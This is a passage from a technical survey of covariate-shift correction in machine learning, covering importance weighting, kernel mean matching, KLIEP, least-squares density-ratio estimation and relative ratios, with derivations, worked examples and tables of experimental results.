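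The results were similar when Sugiyama and colleagues estimated the two input densities from data, but densities are easy to estimate in this example because it has only one input variable. They also applied the method to classification and to brain-computer interfaces, where a user's brain signals change between the training session and later use.

The weighted estimate is right on average, but like the estimator it is meant to tune, it is unreliable when a few observations have very large weights. The validation score then depends mostly on those observations, and the chosen power may change a lot from one sample to the next.

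### Averaging over several powers

In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) propose using several powers instead of choosing one. They fit a linear model by weighted least squares at each power, for example α = 0, 0.1, ..., 1. They then average the eleven sets of coefficients, giving each set a share between 0 and 1.

They choose the shares by minimizing the sum of two terms. The first is the mean squared difference, over the unlabelled target inputs, between the predictions of the averaged model and those of the fully weighted one. The fully weighted fit is the reference because it has almost no bias for the target in large samples. Minimizing this term alone would give the fully weighted fit the entire share. The second term is a penalty that grows with the noise that the averaged and fully weighted models share. For a correctly specified line, this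 penalty involves the same trace as Shimodaira's criterion, so in the example above it would be 2.36 for the unweighted fit and 4.18 for the fully weighted fit.

Multiplying the penalty by 2 makes the sum a nearly unbiased estimate of the target error, apart from an amount that is the same for all shares. Zhang and colleagues also study a multiplier of log n, where n is the sample size. They prove that if the model is misspecified, the target error above the noise approaches that of the best possible set of shares. If the model is correct and the multiplier grows with the sample size, as log n does, the shares concentrate on powers near 0. A researcher therefore does not need to know in advance whether the model is correct. The proofs cover linear models with squared loss and assume bounded weights whose estimation errors shrink fast enough.

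In simulations with 50 to 200 observations and a misspecified model, no method was best in every setting. The unweighted fit did well when the sample was small and the noise large, and stronger weighting did relatively better as the noise fell. The average with the log n penalty stayed competitive throughout.

The researchers then predicted birth weight from US birth certificates, using 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. In each of 1,000 draws, they compared ten methods on 1,000 births from 2024. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same draw, averaged over all draws, in units of 0.01 kg².

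| Labelled births from 2016 | Average of powers (log n) | Power chosen by weighted cross-validation | Power chosen by Shimodaira's criterion | No weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Averaging had the smallest gap at every sample size, and full weighting had the largest of all ten methods. With 50 or 150 births, Shimodaira's criterion also did worse than using no weights. But the differences are small in practice. The largest in the table, between averaging and full weighting with 50 births, is about 0.004, while a model that is typically off by 0.45 kg has a squared error of about 0.2.

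## Selection probabilities and kernel mean matching, 2004 to 2012

Weighted likelihood needs a weight for every training example, but in practice nobody knows the two input distributions that define the weights. Bianca Zadrozny addressed this by estimating each example's probability of selection. Two years later, Jiayuan Huang, Alexander Smola and three co-authors instead looked directly for weights that make the training inputs resemble the target inputs.

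### Correcting the sample with selection probabilities

The bias correction theorem of Zadrozny covers selection on observables, where P(s=1|x, y) = P(s=1|x). If this probability is above zero for every x, then for any classifier h and any loss ℓ

E_q[ ℓ(h(x), y) ] = E_p[ P(s=1) / P(s=1|x) · ℓ(h(x), y) ].

By Bayes' rule, p(x, y) = q(x, y) · P(s=1|x) / P(s=1) when selection depends only on x, so the weight cancels the selection probabilities and leaves the average loss over q. An analyst who does not know P(s=1|x) can estimate it by training a second classifier to predict s from x.

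Zadrozny recommends drawing a new sample with the right proportions instead of weighting the examples. Rejection sampling does this by keeping each training example with a probability proportional to its weight. In the earlier age example, recruiters reached 80% of the young and 20% of the old, which gave weights of 0.625 and 2.5. Rejection sampling keeps every old patient and one young patient in four, so a sample of 800 young and 200 old shrinks to about 200 of each. This works even with learning algorithms that do not accept weights, but it discards about 600 patients. Costing, which Zadrozny published with John Langford and Naoki Abe in 2003, makes up for some of the loss by repeating the draw several times, training a classifier on each sample and averaging the classifiers' predictions.

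Zadrozny tested the weights on records of charity donors. The average donation was 15.62, and donors with higher incomes tended to give more. Zadrozny selected donors from the lower four income levels with probability 0.3 and from the upper four with probability 0.9. Over 1,000 selections, the unweighted average was consistently too high. With weights of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67, the estimates centred on 15.62 and varied slightly more. Since Zadrozny knew the selection probabilities, the experiment confirms the algebra but does not show how well the method works with estimated probabilities.

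Zadrozny argues that the correction matters more for testing a classifier than for training it. Some learning algorithms are insensitive to selection on x, but an error rate is always an average over the inputs, so an unweighted test on selected data can be misleading regardless of which algorithm produced the classifier.

### Local and global learners

Zadrozny calls a learning algorithm local if its output, given unlimited data, depends only on the distribution of y given x, and global if its output also depends on the distribution of x. Selection based only on x changes only the distribution of x, so it should affect global learners but not local ones.

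Zadrozny classifies logistic regression as local, because it models the probability of y given x directly, and naive Bayes as global. Naive Bayes records how often each feature value occurs in each class, then multiplies these frequencies as if the features were independent within a class. If two features overlap, as education and occupation do, it counts the shared information twice. The size of the resulting error depends on how strongly the features are correlated in the sample, and selection can change that correlation.

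A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin on either side. The hard-margin version must classify every training example correctly, and Zadrozny counts it as local. The soft-margin version allows mistakes but adds a penalty for each. It is global because extra examples in one region add to the penalties there and shift the boundary. Decision trees are also global because they split the data on one feature at a time, and the best split depends on how the other features are distributed.

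Zadrozny tested four learners on Adult, a standard set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the biased training samples, people under 30 were nine times as likely to be included as older people. At each sample size, Zadrozny trained every learner on 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples, then measured the errors on the full test set.

For logistic regression, the gap between biased and unbiased training shrank as the samples grew. Naive Bayes got worse as the biased samples grew. The soft-margin SVM made fewer errors with more data, but its gap did not close. The decision-tree program C4.5 did very well, which was surprising for a global learner. Zadrozny suggested that selection had distorted its choice of splits but not the class proportions it estimated at the leaves.

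A year later, Fan, Davidson, Zadrozny and colleagues (2005) revised this scheme in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier’s Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. The scheme had classed logistic regression as local by assuming that the true relation is logistic, and naive Bayes as global by assuming that its independence assumption fails. Fan and colleagues dropped both assumptions and concluded that any of these learners is local when its model class contains the true relation in the data, and global otherwise. Shimodaira had found the same for maximum likelihood, which needs weights only when the model is misspecified.

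Experiments on artificial data with 20 binary features supported this. The probability of the class depended on one feature and the probability of selection on another. Naive Bayes was about as accurate when trained on a biased sample as on an unbiased one. So were decision trees when the class depended on ten of the features and selection on one of the other ten.

Their evidence from real data is more mixed. They trained classifiers on earlier posts to tell two newsgroups apart, then tested them on later posts. Topics change over time. For example, "Waco" was frequent in the early posts about guns but not in the later ones. For comparison, they also split the posts at random. On posts about the Middle East and guns, splitting by date raised a decision tree's error from 10.5% to 20.3% and an SVM's from 18.4% to 21.4%. Fan and colleagues also list logistic regression among the learners that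 selection can harm, but its error changed by at most half a percentage point on each of the six pairs of newsgroups, and it fell on four of them.

This may not have been covariate shift either. Fan and colleagues inferred covariate shift because each newsgroup had the same share of posts in both periods. But a word can become more typical of one group and less typical of the other while the shares stay the same.

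### Matching averages in a feature space

Dividing by an estimated probability is risky where the probability is small. If the source density at some point is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, the weight comes out ten times too large. Partly for this reason, *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006) proposed kernel mean matching, which estimates no densities or selection probabilities. It uses only the source and target inputs, and weights the source inputs so that their average in a kernel feature space matches that of the target inputs.

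Suppose the source patients average 40 years old and the target patients average 55. Many different sets of weights would raise the source average to 55, including some that mix 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds. Matching the average of age squared as well would also match the spread, and each further feature would rule out another difference between the weighted source and the target. Let Φ(x) be the list of features for an input x.

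A kernel allows the list to be very long, because nobody has to compute it. The kernel k(x, x') measures how similar two inputs are, and it equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x'), the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x') = exp(−σ‖x − x'‖²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its list of features is infinite.

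The Gaussian kernel is also universal, which means that on a bounded region, weighted sums of its features can come as close as desired to any continuous function. In a technical report that accompanied the paper, Huang and colleagues prove that with a universal kernel, two different distributions always have different feature averages. Some continuous function has a different average under each distribution, so a weighted sum of features close enough to that function must also have different averages. The feature averages determine the average of any such sum, so they must differ too.

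It follows that the exact solution is the importance weight. Suppose that ŵ(x) is never negative, averages 1 over the source and satisfies

E_p[ ŵ(x) · Φ(x) ] = E_q[ Φ(x) ].

Then ŵ(x) · p(x) is a probability distribution with the same feature average as q(x). The two must be the same distribution, so ŵ(x) = q(x)/p(x) = w(x). This step assumes overlap, since otherwise no weights can turn p into q.

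### The quadratic program

With n source inputs x_1, ..., x_n and m target inputs x'_1, ..., x'_m, sample averages replace the expectations. The method then minimizes the squared distance

‖ (1/n) Σ_i ŵ_i Φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ_j Φ(x'_j) ‖².

Expanding the square leaves only inner products of features, and the kernel supplies all of them:

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ŵ_i ŵ_j k(x_i, x_j) − (2/nm) Σ_i Σ_j ŵ_i k(x_i, x'_j) + constant.

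Let K be the n-by-n matrix with entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j), and let κ_i = (n/m) Σ_j k(x_i, x'_j). Multiplying by n²/2 and dropping the constant gives

minimize ½ ŵᵀKŵ − κᵀŵ

subject to 0 ≤ ŵ_i ≤ B for every i, and |Σ_i ŵ_i − n| ≤ nε.

This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. The number κ_i is large if many target inputs lie near x_i, which raises that example's weight. The term with K penalizes large weights on source examples that are close together, so the weight in a crowded region is divided among its examples.

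The first constraint caps every weight at B, and the second keeps the average weight near 1. True weights average exactly 1 over the source distribution, but their average over a finite sample varies with a standard deviation of at most B/(2√n). Huang and colleagues therefore recommend an ε on the order of B/√n.

In the age example, take 800 young and 200 old source patients, with 500 of each in the target. Let the kernel be 1 for two patients in the same age group and 0 otherwise, so κ_i = 500 for every source patient. Without the constraints, the objective is minimized when Kŵ = κ, so the weights in each group must add up to 500. Each young patient gets a weight of 500/800 = 0.625 and each old patient 500/200 = 2.5, the same weights as before.

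In practice the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a kernel and, for the Gaussian kernel, the value of σ.
2. Compute K from the source inputs, and κ from the source and target inputs together.
3. Choose B and ε, and solve the quadratic program for the n weights.
4. Train the model on the labelled source data, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight. In a soft-margin SVM, the weight multiplies the penalty for a mistake on that example.

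The second step limits how many source examples the method can handle, because K has n² entries, or 100 million for 10,000 examples. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, count such large optimization problems among the main drawbacks of weighting methods. They propose weights that need no optimization, where ŵ_i is n/m times the number of target inputs whose nearest source input is x_i.

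### Experiments with simulated selection

Huang and colleagues compared training without weights, with weights from the true selection probabilities, and with kernel mean matching, which did not use those probabilities. On Shimodaira's cubic example, kernel mean matching had a lower error than both the true density ratio and Shimodaira's criterion.

Their most detailed test used an SVM to separate benign from malignant cases in a breast cancer dataset of 699 cases, each with nine integer features. They biased the training data in three ways.

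- They selected cases with a value above 5 on one feature with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2, and did this for each feature in turn. Kernel mean matching consistently beat unweighted training and did at least as well as the true probabilities.
- They made selection less likely the further a case was from the average case on all nine features together. The result was the same.
- They selected by the label, taking benign cases with probability 0.1 and malignant ones with probability 0.9. Kernel mean matching still beat unweighted training, and with large training sets it beat the true probabilities.

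The last result is unexpected because the method assumes covariate shift, and selection by label violates that assumption. Here the selection divides the odds that a case is benign by nine, so a case that looks 50% likely to be benign in the population would be only 10% likely in the training data.

A probable explanation is that the two classes are nearly separable, since even unweighted classifiers erred on only about 5% of cases in a related test. A case that is 99.9% likely to be benign in the population is still 99.1% likely to be benign in the selected data. If almost every case is this clear, selecting on y is almost the same as selecting on x. Benign-looking inputs are then too rare in the training data, and the method can detect this shortage and give them more weight without using any labels. Where the classes overlap a lot, weights based on x would leave much of the bias.

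The researchers ran 23 more tests on other benchmark data, again with simulated selection. Kernel mean matching was the most accurate method in 13 of them, tied with weighting by the true selection probabilities in four, and was less accurate than that weighting in six. It beat unweighted training in all 23. The table shows seven of the tests. For regression, the error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome, so a model that predicts the average outcome for every case scores about 1.

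| Data | Selection by | No weights | True probabilities | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (regression) | Outcome | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| California housing (regression) | Outcome | 2.29 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| Ailerons (regression) | Outcome | 1.50 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Computer activity (regression) | Inputs | 10 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Handwritten 6 or 8, third run | Inputs | 54% | 50% | 16% |
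| Breast cancer | Inputs | 5% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| German credit | Inputs | 28.3% | 28.2% | 28.0% |

These results are weaker than the number of wins suggests. In six of the 12 regression runs, including three in the table, even the model trained with kernel mean matching scored above 1, which is worse than predicting the average. On the German credit data, the gain is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. Huang and colleagues also found no improvement on data sets with smaller samples, because weighting reduces the effective number of training examples even further.

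Estimated weights can work better than the true ones, partly because the true weights are right for the population but not for a particular sample. Suppose that by chance the source sample in the age example contains 850 young patients and 150 old ones. With the true weights, old patients make up only 41% of the weighted sample. Kernel mean matching would give each old patient a weight of 500/150 ≈ 3.33 and each young one 500/850 ≈ 0.59, so each group would make up exactly half of the weighted sample.

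The researchers simulated the selection in the breast cancer and benchmark tests, and in another test on gene activity in prostate tissue. In one experiment, the shift was real. They trained an SVM on gene measurements from one breast cancer study and tested it on those from another, using 2,166 genes that both studies had measured. Weighting significantly improved accuracy here too. Arthur Gretton and his coauthors published a fuller account of the method in 2009.

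### Large weights and the kernel width

Huang and colleagues included a warning about B. Suppose the weights are exactly right, and that no weight exceeds B and no feature list has length above R. They proved that with probability 1 − δ the distance between the two feature averages is at most

(1 + √(−2 log(δ/2))) · R · √(B²/n + 1/m).

A tenfold increase in B requires 100 times as many source examples to keep the first term under the root the same. So if the two populations are very different, even perfect weights will match the averages poorly unless the sample is huge.

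The number of input variables usually affects B, although it does not appear in the formula. Shimodaira's example has one input variable, and its largest weight is 3.64. With ten independent inputs that each shifted in the same way, the largest weight would be 3.64¹⁰, or about 400,000.

In the experiments, B was 1,000 and ε was (√n − 1)/√n, which makes both constraints loose. With 200 training examples, the average weight can be between 0.07 and 1.93. The weights add up to at most 386, so no single weight can reach the cap of 1,000.

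A lower cap makes the weights more stable but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) studies conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To deal with poor overlap, one version of the method chooses both the weights for the source examples and which target inputs to keep. It gives no coverage guarantee for target inputs that have few source examples nearby. On molecular property data, the researchers report at least halving the gap between intended and actual coverage compared with existing methods.

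Choosing the width of the Gaussian kernel is also difficult. If the kernel is very narrow (a large σ), hardly any two inputs count as similar. K is then close to the identity matrix, κ is close to zero and the weights are nearly equal, so there is almost no correction. If the kernel is very wide, all inputs count as similar, and almost any weights with the right total give a good match. The width cannot be chosen by comparing minimized distances, because changing the width changes how the distance is measured. Importance-weighted cross-validation is not enough by itself either, since it needs the weights that the width determines.

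Huang and colleagues used the same kernel parameter σ for matching as for the SVM or regression, with values from 10⁻¹² to 1,000 depending on the data. They noted that separate values might work better. Their kernels were fairly wide, which they took as a sign that the method helps most when the function to be learned is smooth.

### Convergence rates

The warning about B concerns how well the averages match, and the technical report relates this match to the error of the final estimate. If a model's expected loss at x is a weighted sum of the kernel's features, and the coefficient vector has norm at most C, then the mismatch in the feature averages can bias the estimated target risk by at most C times its size. The individual weights can therefore be far from the true ones as long as the averages match. Corinna Cortes and colleagues extended such bounds to trained models in 2008.

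Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, studied the simpler task of estimating the average outcome in the target population. If the outcome is a fixed classifier's loss, this average is the classifier's target risk. They found that how fast the estimate converges depends on how well the kernel suits f(x), the average outcome at x.

The best case is when f is itself a weighted sum of the kernel's features with coefficients of finite length, written ‖f‖. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel, the error is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most

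(1 + 2‖f‖) · √(2 · (B²/n + 1/m) · log(6/δ)).

Yu and Szepesvári call this condition on f nearly impossible to satisfy. They also consider functions that such sums can only approximate. The table gives approximate rates for the case where n and m grow together.

| Relation between f and the kernel | The bound shrinks like | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| f is a weighted sum of the features | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
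| Sums approximate f moderately well (smoothness θ = 2) | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| Sums approximate f very slowly (s = 1) | 1 / log n | The square of n, such as 1,000,000 instead of 1,000 |

In general, the second rate is n^(−θ/(2(θ+2))), which approaches the first as θ grows, and the third is (log n)^(−s). The third rate is the slowest and applies when the kernel is very smooth but the function is less smooth, for example because it has a kink. The Gaussian kernel, the most popular choice in practice, is infinitely smooth, so it has the weakest guarantee for such functions.

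These are upper bounds, and actual errors may be much smaller. Even the best-case bound is too loose to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. With B = 3.64, ‖f‖ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples from each population, it is about 1.1, while the outcome itself only ranges from 0 to 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 490,000 examples from each population.

Yu and Szepesvári also compared kernel mean matching with a plug-in method that uses no weights. It fits a regression to the source data and averages the predictions over the target inputs, since f is the same in both populations. Their bound for this method shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4), however smooth f is, and reaching that rate requires knowing the smoothness in advance. However, the bound grows more slowly with B than the one for kernel mean matching. They concluded that kernel mean matching is superior, and Lang and colleagues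 repeat this conclusion. Comparing two upper bounds does not prove it, because a sharper analysis of the plug-in method could reverse the order.

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) still describes kernel mean matching as the most popular algorithm for covariate shift and one of the few with guarantees for the whole procedure. Those guarantees assume independent observations, but measurements from neighbouring places or consecutive days are not independent. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, adapted the 2012 proof by replacing the number of observations with a smaller effective number. They found that a smooth loss is easier for the kernel to match but changes little from one measurement to the next, so each new measurement adds less information. On three sets of real monitoring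 data, confidence intervals that ignored the dependence contained the true risk less often than they should have, and the corrected intervals substantially reduced this shortfall.

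## Estimating the density ratio directly, from 2007

Kernel mean matching produces one weight per source example, but no formula for the weight at a new input. Starting in 2007, researchers developed methods that estimate the function w(x) = q(x)/p(x) itself, using only unlabelled inputs from the two populations. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls these direct methods the prevailing approach.

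### Dividing one density estimate by another

Estimating p from the source inputs and q from the target inputs, then dividing, works with one or two input variables but becomes unreliable with many. The usual method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump at each observation and adds the bumps up. With ten variables, each cut into ten intervals, there are ten billion cells, and almost all of them contain no observations. Both estimates are then close to zero nearly everywhere, and dividing one tiny, uncertain number by another gives almost arbitrary weights.

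Estimating the two densities separately is also harder than necessary. Suppose patients' records contain 50 variables with complicated relationships, but the target differs from the source only in its share of old patients. Each density is a complicated function of all 50 variables, but their ratio takes only two values, 0.625 for young patients and 2.5 for old ones.

Dividing estimated densities can still work if the analyst knows what family the two distributions belong to. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* proves this for estimating the target average of a quantity between −1 and 1, with an error of about ε. If w exceeds B/4 for at most a fraction ε of target inputs, it is enough to estimate q with an error of ε and p with an error of ε/B, measured by total variation distance, and to discard source examples whose estimated weight exceeds B. Estimating the average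 then takes on the order of B²/ε² labelled examples. If both distributions are normal with d variables and close to each other, about d²/ε² examples from each are enough. The proof shows that good density estimates can yield useful weights, contrary to common belief, but it does not help when nobody knows a suitable family.

### Weights from a classifier

A classifier trained to distinguish target inputs from source inputs also yields the density ratio. Bickel first published this result with Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer in 2007, and derives it in *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions* (2009).

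Pool n source inputs and m target inputs, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x from the pool came from the target. If g(x) is the density of the pooled inputs, Bayes' rule gives

q(x) = η(x) · g(x) / (m/(n+m)) and p(x) = (1 − η(x)) · g(x) / (n/(n+m)).

The pooled density cancels when one is divided by the other:

w(x) = (n/m) · η(x) / (1 − η(x)).

The weight is the classifier's odds times n/m, the ratio of the source sample size to the target sample size. In the age example, suppose the source sample has 800 young and 200 old patients, and the target sample has 200 of each. Of the 1,000 young patients, 200 came from the target, so the odds are 200/800 = 0.25. Of the 400 old patients, 200 came from the target, so the odds are 1. Multiplying by 1,000/400 = 2.5 gives the familiar weights of 0.625 and 2.5. Without the factor n/m, the estimate of the target risk would be wrong.

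Zadrozny had also estimated weights with a classifier, but hers separated the selected members of one population from the rejected ones. Bickel's version needs only a sample of inputs from each population, not a selection process. As Bickel acknowledges, Prentice and Pyke had used a similar formula in 1979 for case-control studies in medicine.

Logistic regression is a common choice of classifier, and it assumes that ln w is a linear function of the variables. This is exactly true for two normal distributions with the same spread. In Shimodaira's example the spreads differ, so the regression would also need x² as a variable. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* gives the first full guarantee for weights from logistic regression, for distributions in the same exponential family, a class that includes the normal, gamma and Poisson distributions. With D parameters and two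 distributions at most B apart, estimating the target average takes at most on the order of B⁴D/ε⁸ examples. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 256, so it is more useful for showing that the method can work than for choosing a sample size. A similar bound holds for kernel logistic regression if the ratio is well behaved, even when p and q are highly irregular.

The weights depend on the classifier's probabilities, not just its decisions, so the classifier has to be well calibrated. With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.995 gives 199. Laghuvarapu and colleagues warn about this sensitivity and about highly variable weights when the two populations hardly overlap.

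Bickel also objected to estimating the weights first and then training the predictor, because errors in one step affect the best choice in the other. He therefore fitted the parameters of both models in a single optimization. On spam filtering, text classification and landmine detection, the joint method beat both unweighted training and separate density estimates, but the simpler two-step procedure performed about as well.

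### KLIEP

In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues chose the weight function that makes the target inputs most likely, a method they called the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP).

Any candidate ŵ turns the source density into an estimate of the target density, ŵ(x) · p(x). Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from q is

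E_q[ log ( q(x) / (ŵ(x) · p(x)) ) ] = E_q[ log w(x) ] − E_q[ log ŵ(x) ].

Only the last term depends on ŵ, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the average of log ŵ over the target. Without a constraint, ŵ could grow forever. But ŵ(x) · p(x) has to be a probability density, which requires ŵ to average 1 over the source. With source inputs x_i and target inputs x'_j, the problem is to

maximize (1/m) Σ_j log ŵ(x'_j)

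subject to (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) = 1 and ŵ ≥ 0.

For the two age groups, this means maximizing 0.5 · log ŵ(young) + 0.5 · log ŵ(old) subject to 0.8 · ŵ(young) + 0.2 · ŵ(old) = 1. The solution is again ŵ(young) = 0.625 and ŵ(old) = 2.5.

For general inputs, Sugiyama and colleagues write ŵ(x) = Σ c_k ψ_k(x) with coefficients c_k ≥ 0, where each ψ_k is a Gaussian bump centred on a target input. They use at most 100 bumps. Centring them on target inputs gives the estimate more detail where target inputs are dense, which is where w tends to be large and detail is most needed. Fitting the coefficients is a convex problem, so a simple iterative search finds the best ones, many of which are usually zero.

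KLIEP also includes a way to choose the kernel width. For each candidate width, the analyst splits the target inputs into parts, fits ŵ without one part, and computes the average of log ŵ on that part. The analyst then chooses the width with the highest average. This requires no labels and no held-out source examples. Kernel mean matching had no such method because it gives no weight for a held-out input, although Bickel later derived an extension that does.

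Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues proved in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008) that, with a fixed set of bumps, the estimate approaches the best available one at the rate n^(−1/2). The rate is slightly slower when the bumps are centred on the data. Their proofs assume that w lies between two positive constants.

### The first comparisons

Sugiyama and colleagues first compared the methods on normal distributions that differed by one standard deviation in a single variable. They used 100 source inputs, 1,000 target inputs and between 1 and 20 variables. The error of the separate density estimates rose sharply with the number of variables, while the direct methods had smaller errors if their kernel widths suited the data. With widths chosen by cross-validation, KLIEP did significantly better than logistic regression. That result is weak evidence about ordinary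 logistic regression, because they fitted the logistic model to Gaussian kernels instead of the original variables. The true ln w is linear in the original variables, so ordinary logistic regression would have fitted it exactly.

They then trained predictors on nine benchmark data sets, with 100 training examples and 500 test examples in each of 100 runs. The table shows test errors relative to unweighted training, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

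| Data | KLIEP | Separate densities | Logistic regression | Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | Kernel mean matching, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin-8fm (regression) | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| Abalone (regression) | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Ringnorm (classification) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Twonorm (classification) | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
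| Average of all nine | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.20 |

KLIEP was the only method to beat unweighted training on all nine data sets. Estimating the two densities separately made predictions worse on seven of them. Logistic regression failed on four closely related regression data sets, including kin-8fm, and helped on the other five. The kernel width mattered as much as the method, since changing it from 0.3 to 1 doubled the error of kernel mean matching on kin-8fm.

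The average gain of 6% is small, but the shift was also small. The researchers accepted an example into the test set with probability min(1, 4x²), where x was one of the example's inputs, scaled to between 0 and 1. If x is evenly spread over that range, no true weight exceeds 1.5.

### Least squares

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, replaced the logarithm with a squared error. The expected squared error of ŵ over the source is

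E_p[ (ŵ(x) − w(x))² ] = E_p[ ŵ(x)² ] − 2 E_p[ w(x) · ŵ(x) ] + E_p[ w(x)² ].

The last term does not depend on ŵ, so we can drop it, and the middle term equals −2 E_q[ŵ(x)] by the weighting identity. The two remaining expectations do not involve the unknown w, so we can estimate them with sample averages.

With ŵ(x) = Σ c_k ψ_k(x) as before, let H be the matrix whose entry H_kl is the source average of ψ_k · ψ_l, and let h_k be the target average of ψ_k. The method, known as least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), minimizes

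½ cᵀHc − hᵀc plus a penalty on large coefficients,

with every c_k ≥ 0. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the condition on the signs and uses the penalty (λ/2) Σ c_k². Setting the derivative to zero then gives the solution in one line:

c = (H + λI)⁻¹ h, where I is the identity matrix.

With 100 bumps, this requires solving one system of 100 linear equations, with no iterative search. The leave-one-out cross-validation score can also be computed from a formula, so choosing λ and the kernel width takes little computation. Kanamori and colleagues found uLSIF about as accurate as the best existing method and faster to compute. However, some weights can come out negative, and the analyst has to set those to zero.

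In the age example, with one ψ for each group, H has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and both entries of h are 0.5. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With λ = 0.1, they become 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67. The penalty shrinks the rarer group's weight more.

Least squares is also similar to kernel mean matching. With λ = 0, solving Hc = h makes the weighted source average of each ψ_k equal its target average. Kernel mean matching imposes the same kind of condition but lets each source example have its own weight.

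### One family of losses

The classifier, KLIEP and least squares all measure the distance between w and ŵ with a Bregman divergence, as Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed. For a convex function f, the divergence between numbers a and b is

B_f(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) − f'(b) · (a − b),

the height of f at a above the line that touches f at b. Averaging B_f(w, ŵ) over the source gives

E_p[ f'(ŵ) · ŵ − f(ŵ) ] − E_q[ f'(ŵ) ] + constant.

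As with least squares, w appears outside the constant only in the product w · f'(ŵ), whose source average equals the target average of f'(ŵ). Each choice of f therefore gives a loss that an analyst can compute from two samples of inputs. *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the functions that produce the known methods.

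| Method | f(t) | Loss to minimize | Penalty for halving a weight of 10 | Penalty for halving a weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (t − 1)²/2 | ½ E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ] | 12.5 | 0.00125 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_p[ŵ] − E_q[log ŵ] | 1.93 | 0.019 |
| Logistic regression, equal samples | t log t − (t + 1) log(t + 1) | E_p[log(1 + ŵ)] − E_q[log(ŵ/(1 + ŵ))] | 0.26 | 0.018 |

In the last two columns, least squares penalizes the same proportional error 10,000 times as heavily on the large weight as on the small one. The factor is 100 for KLIEP and about 15 for logistic regression. Least squares therefore fits the largest weights most closely, although the source sample provides the least information about them.

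Zhang and colleagues used the common form to track a target distribution that keeps changing and supplies one unlabelled input at each step. They combined estimators that use past data from windows of different lengths. The predictor's average excess loss over T steps shrinks like (V/T)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where V is the total change in the target distribution. If the target changes at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T and the bound stops improving.

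### Ratios that cannot exceed a limit

If the source is normal with mean 0 and the target is normal with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1, then w(x) = exp(x − ½), which grows without limit. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) replaces w with the relative ratio

w_α(x) = q(x) / (αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)) = w(x) / (αw(x) + 1 − α),

where α is now the share of the target in a mixture, and not Shimodaira's power. Since the denominator is at least αq(x), the relative ratio never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.5, weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 become 0.18, 1, 1.82 and 1.98.

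*Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) keeps the least-squares formula for c and changes only the matrix H, which now averages over the mixture instead of the source. In tests with 300 inputs from each distribution, the estimates tended to improve as α rose from 0 to 0.95, because the function to be estimated became smoother.

However, a model trained with relative weights is no longer trained for the target. In the age example with α = 0.5, the weights are 0.77 and 1.43. The original classifier's weighted error rate, after dividing by the total weight, is 9.8%. Its unweighted error rate is 8% and its true target error rate is 12.5%, so more than half of the bias remains.

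Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, remove this bias by converting the relative ratio back. They estimate w_α with a kernel method, cap it slightly below 1/α, and compute

w(x) = (1 − α) · w_α(x) / (1 − α · w_α(x)).

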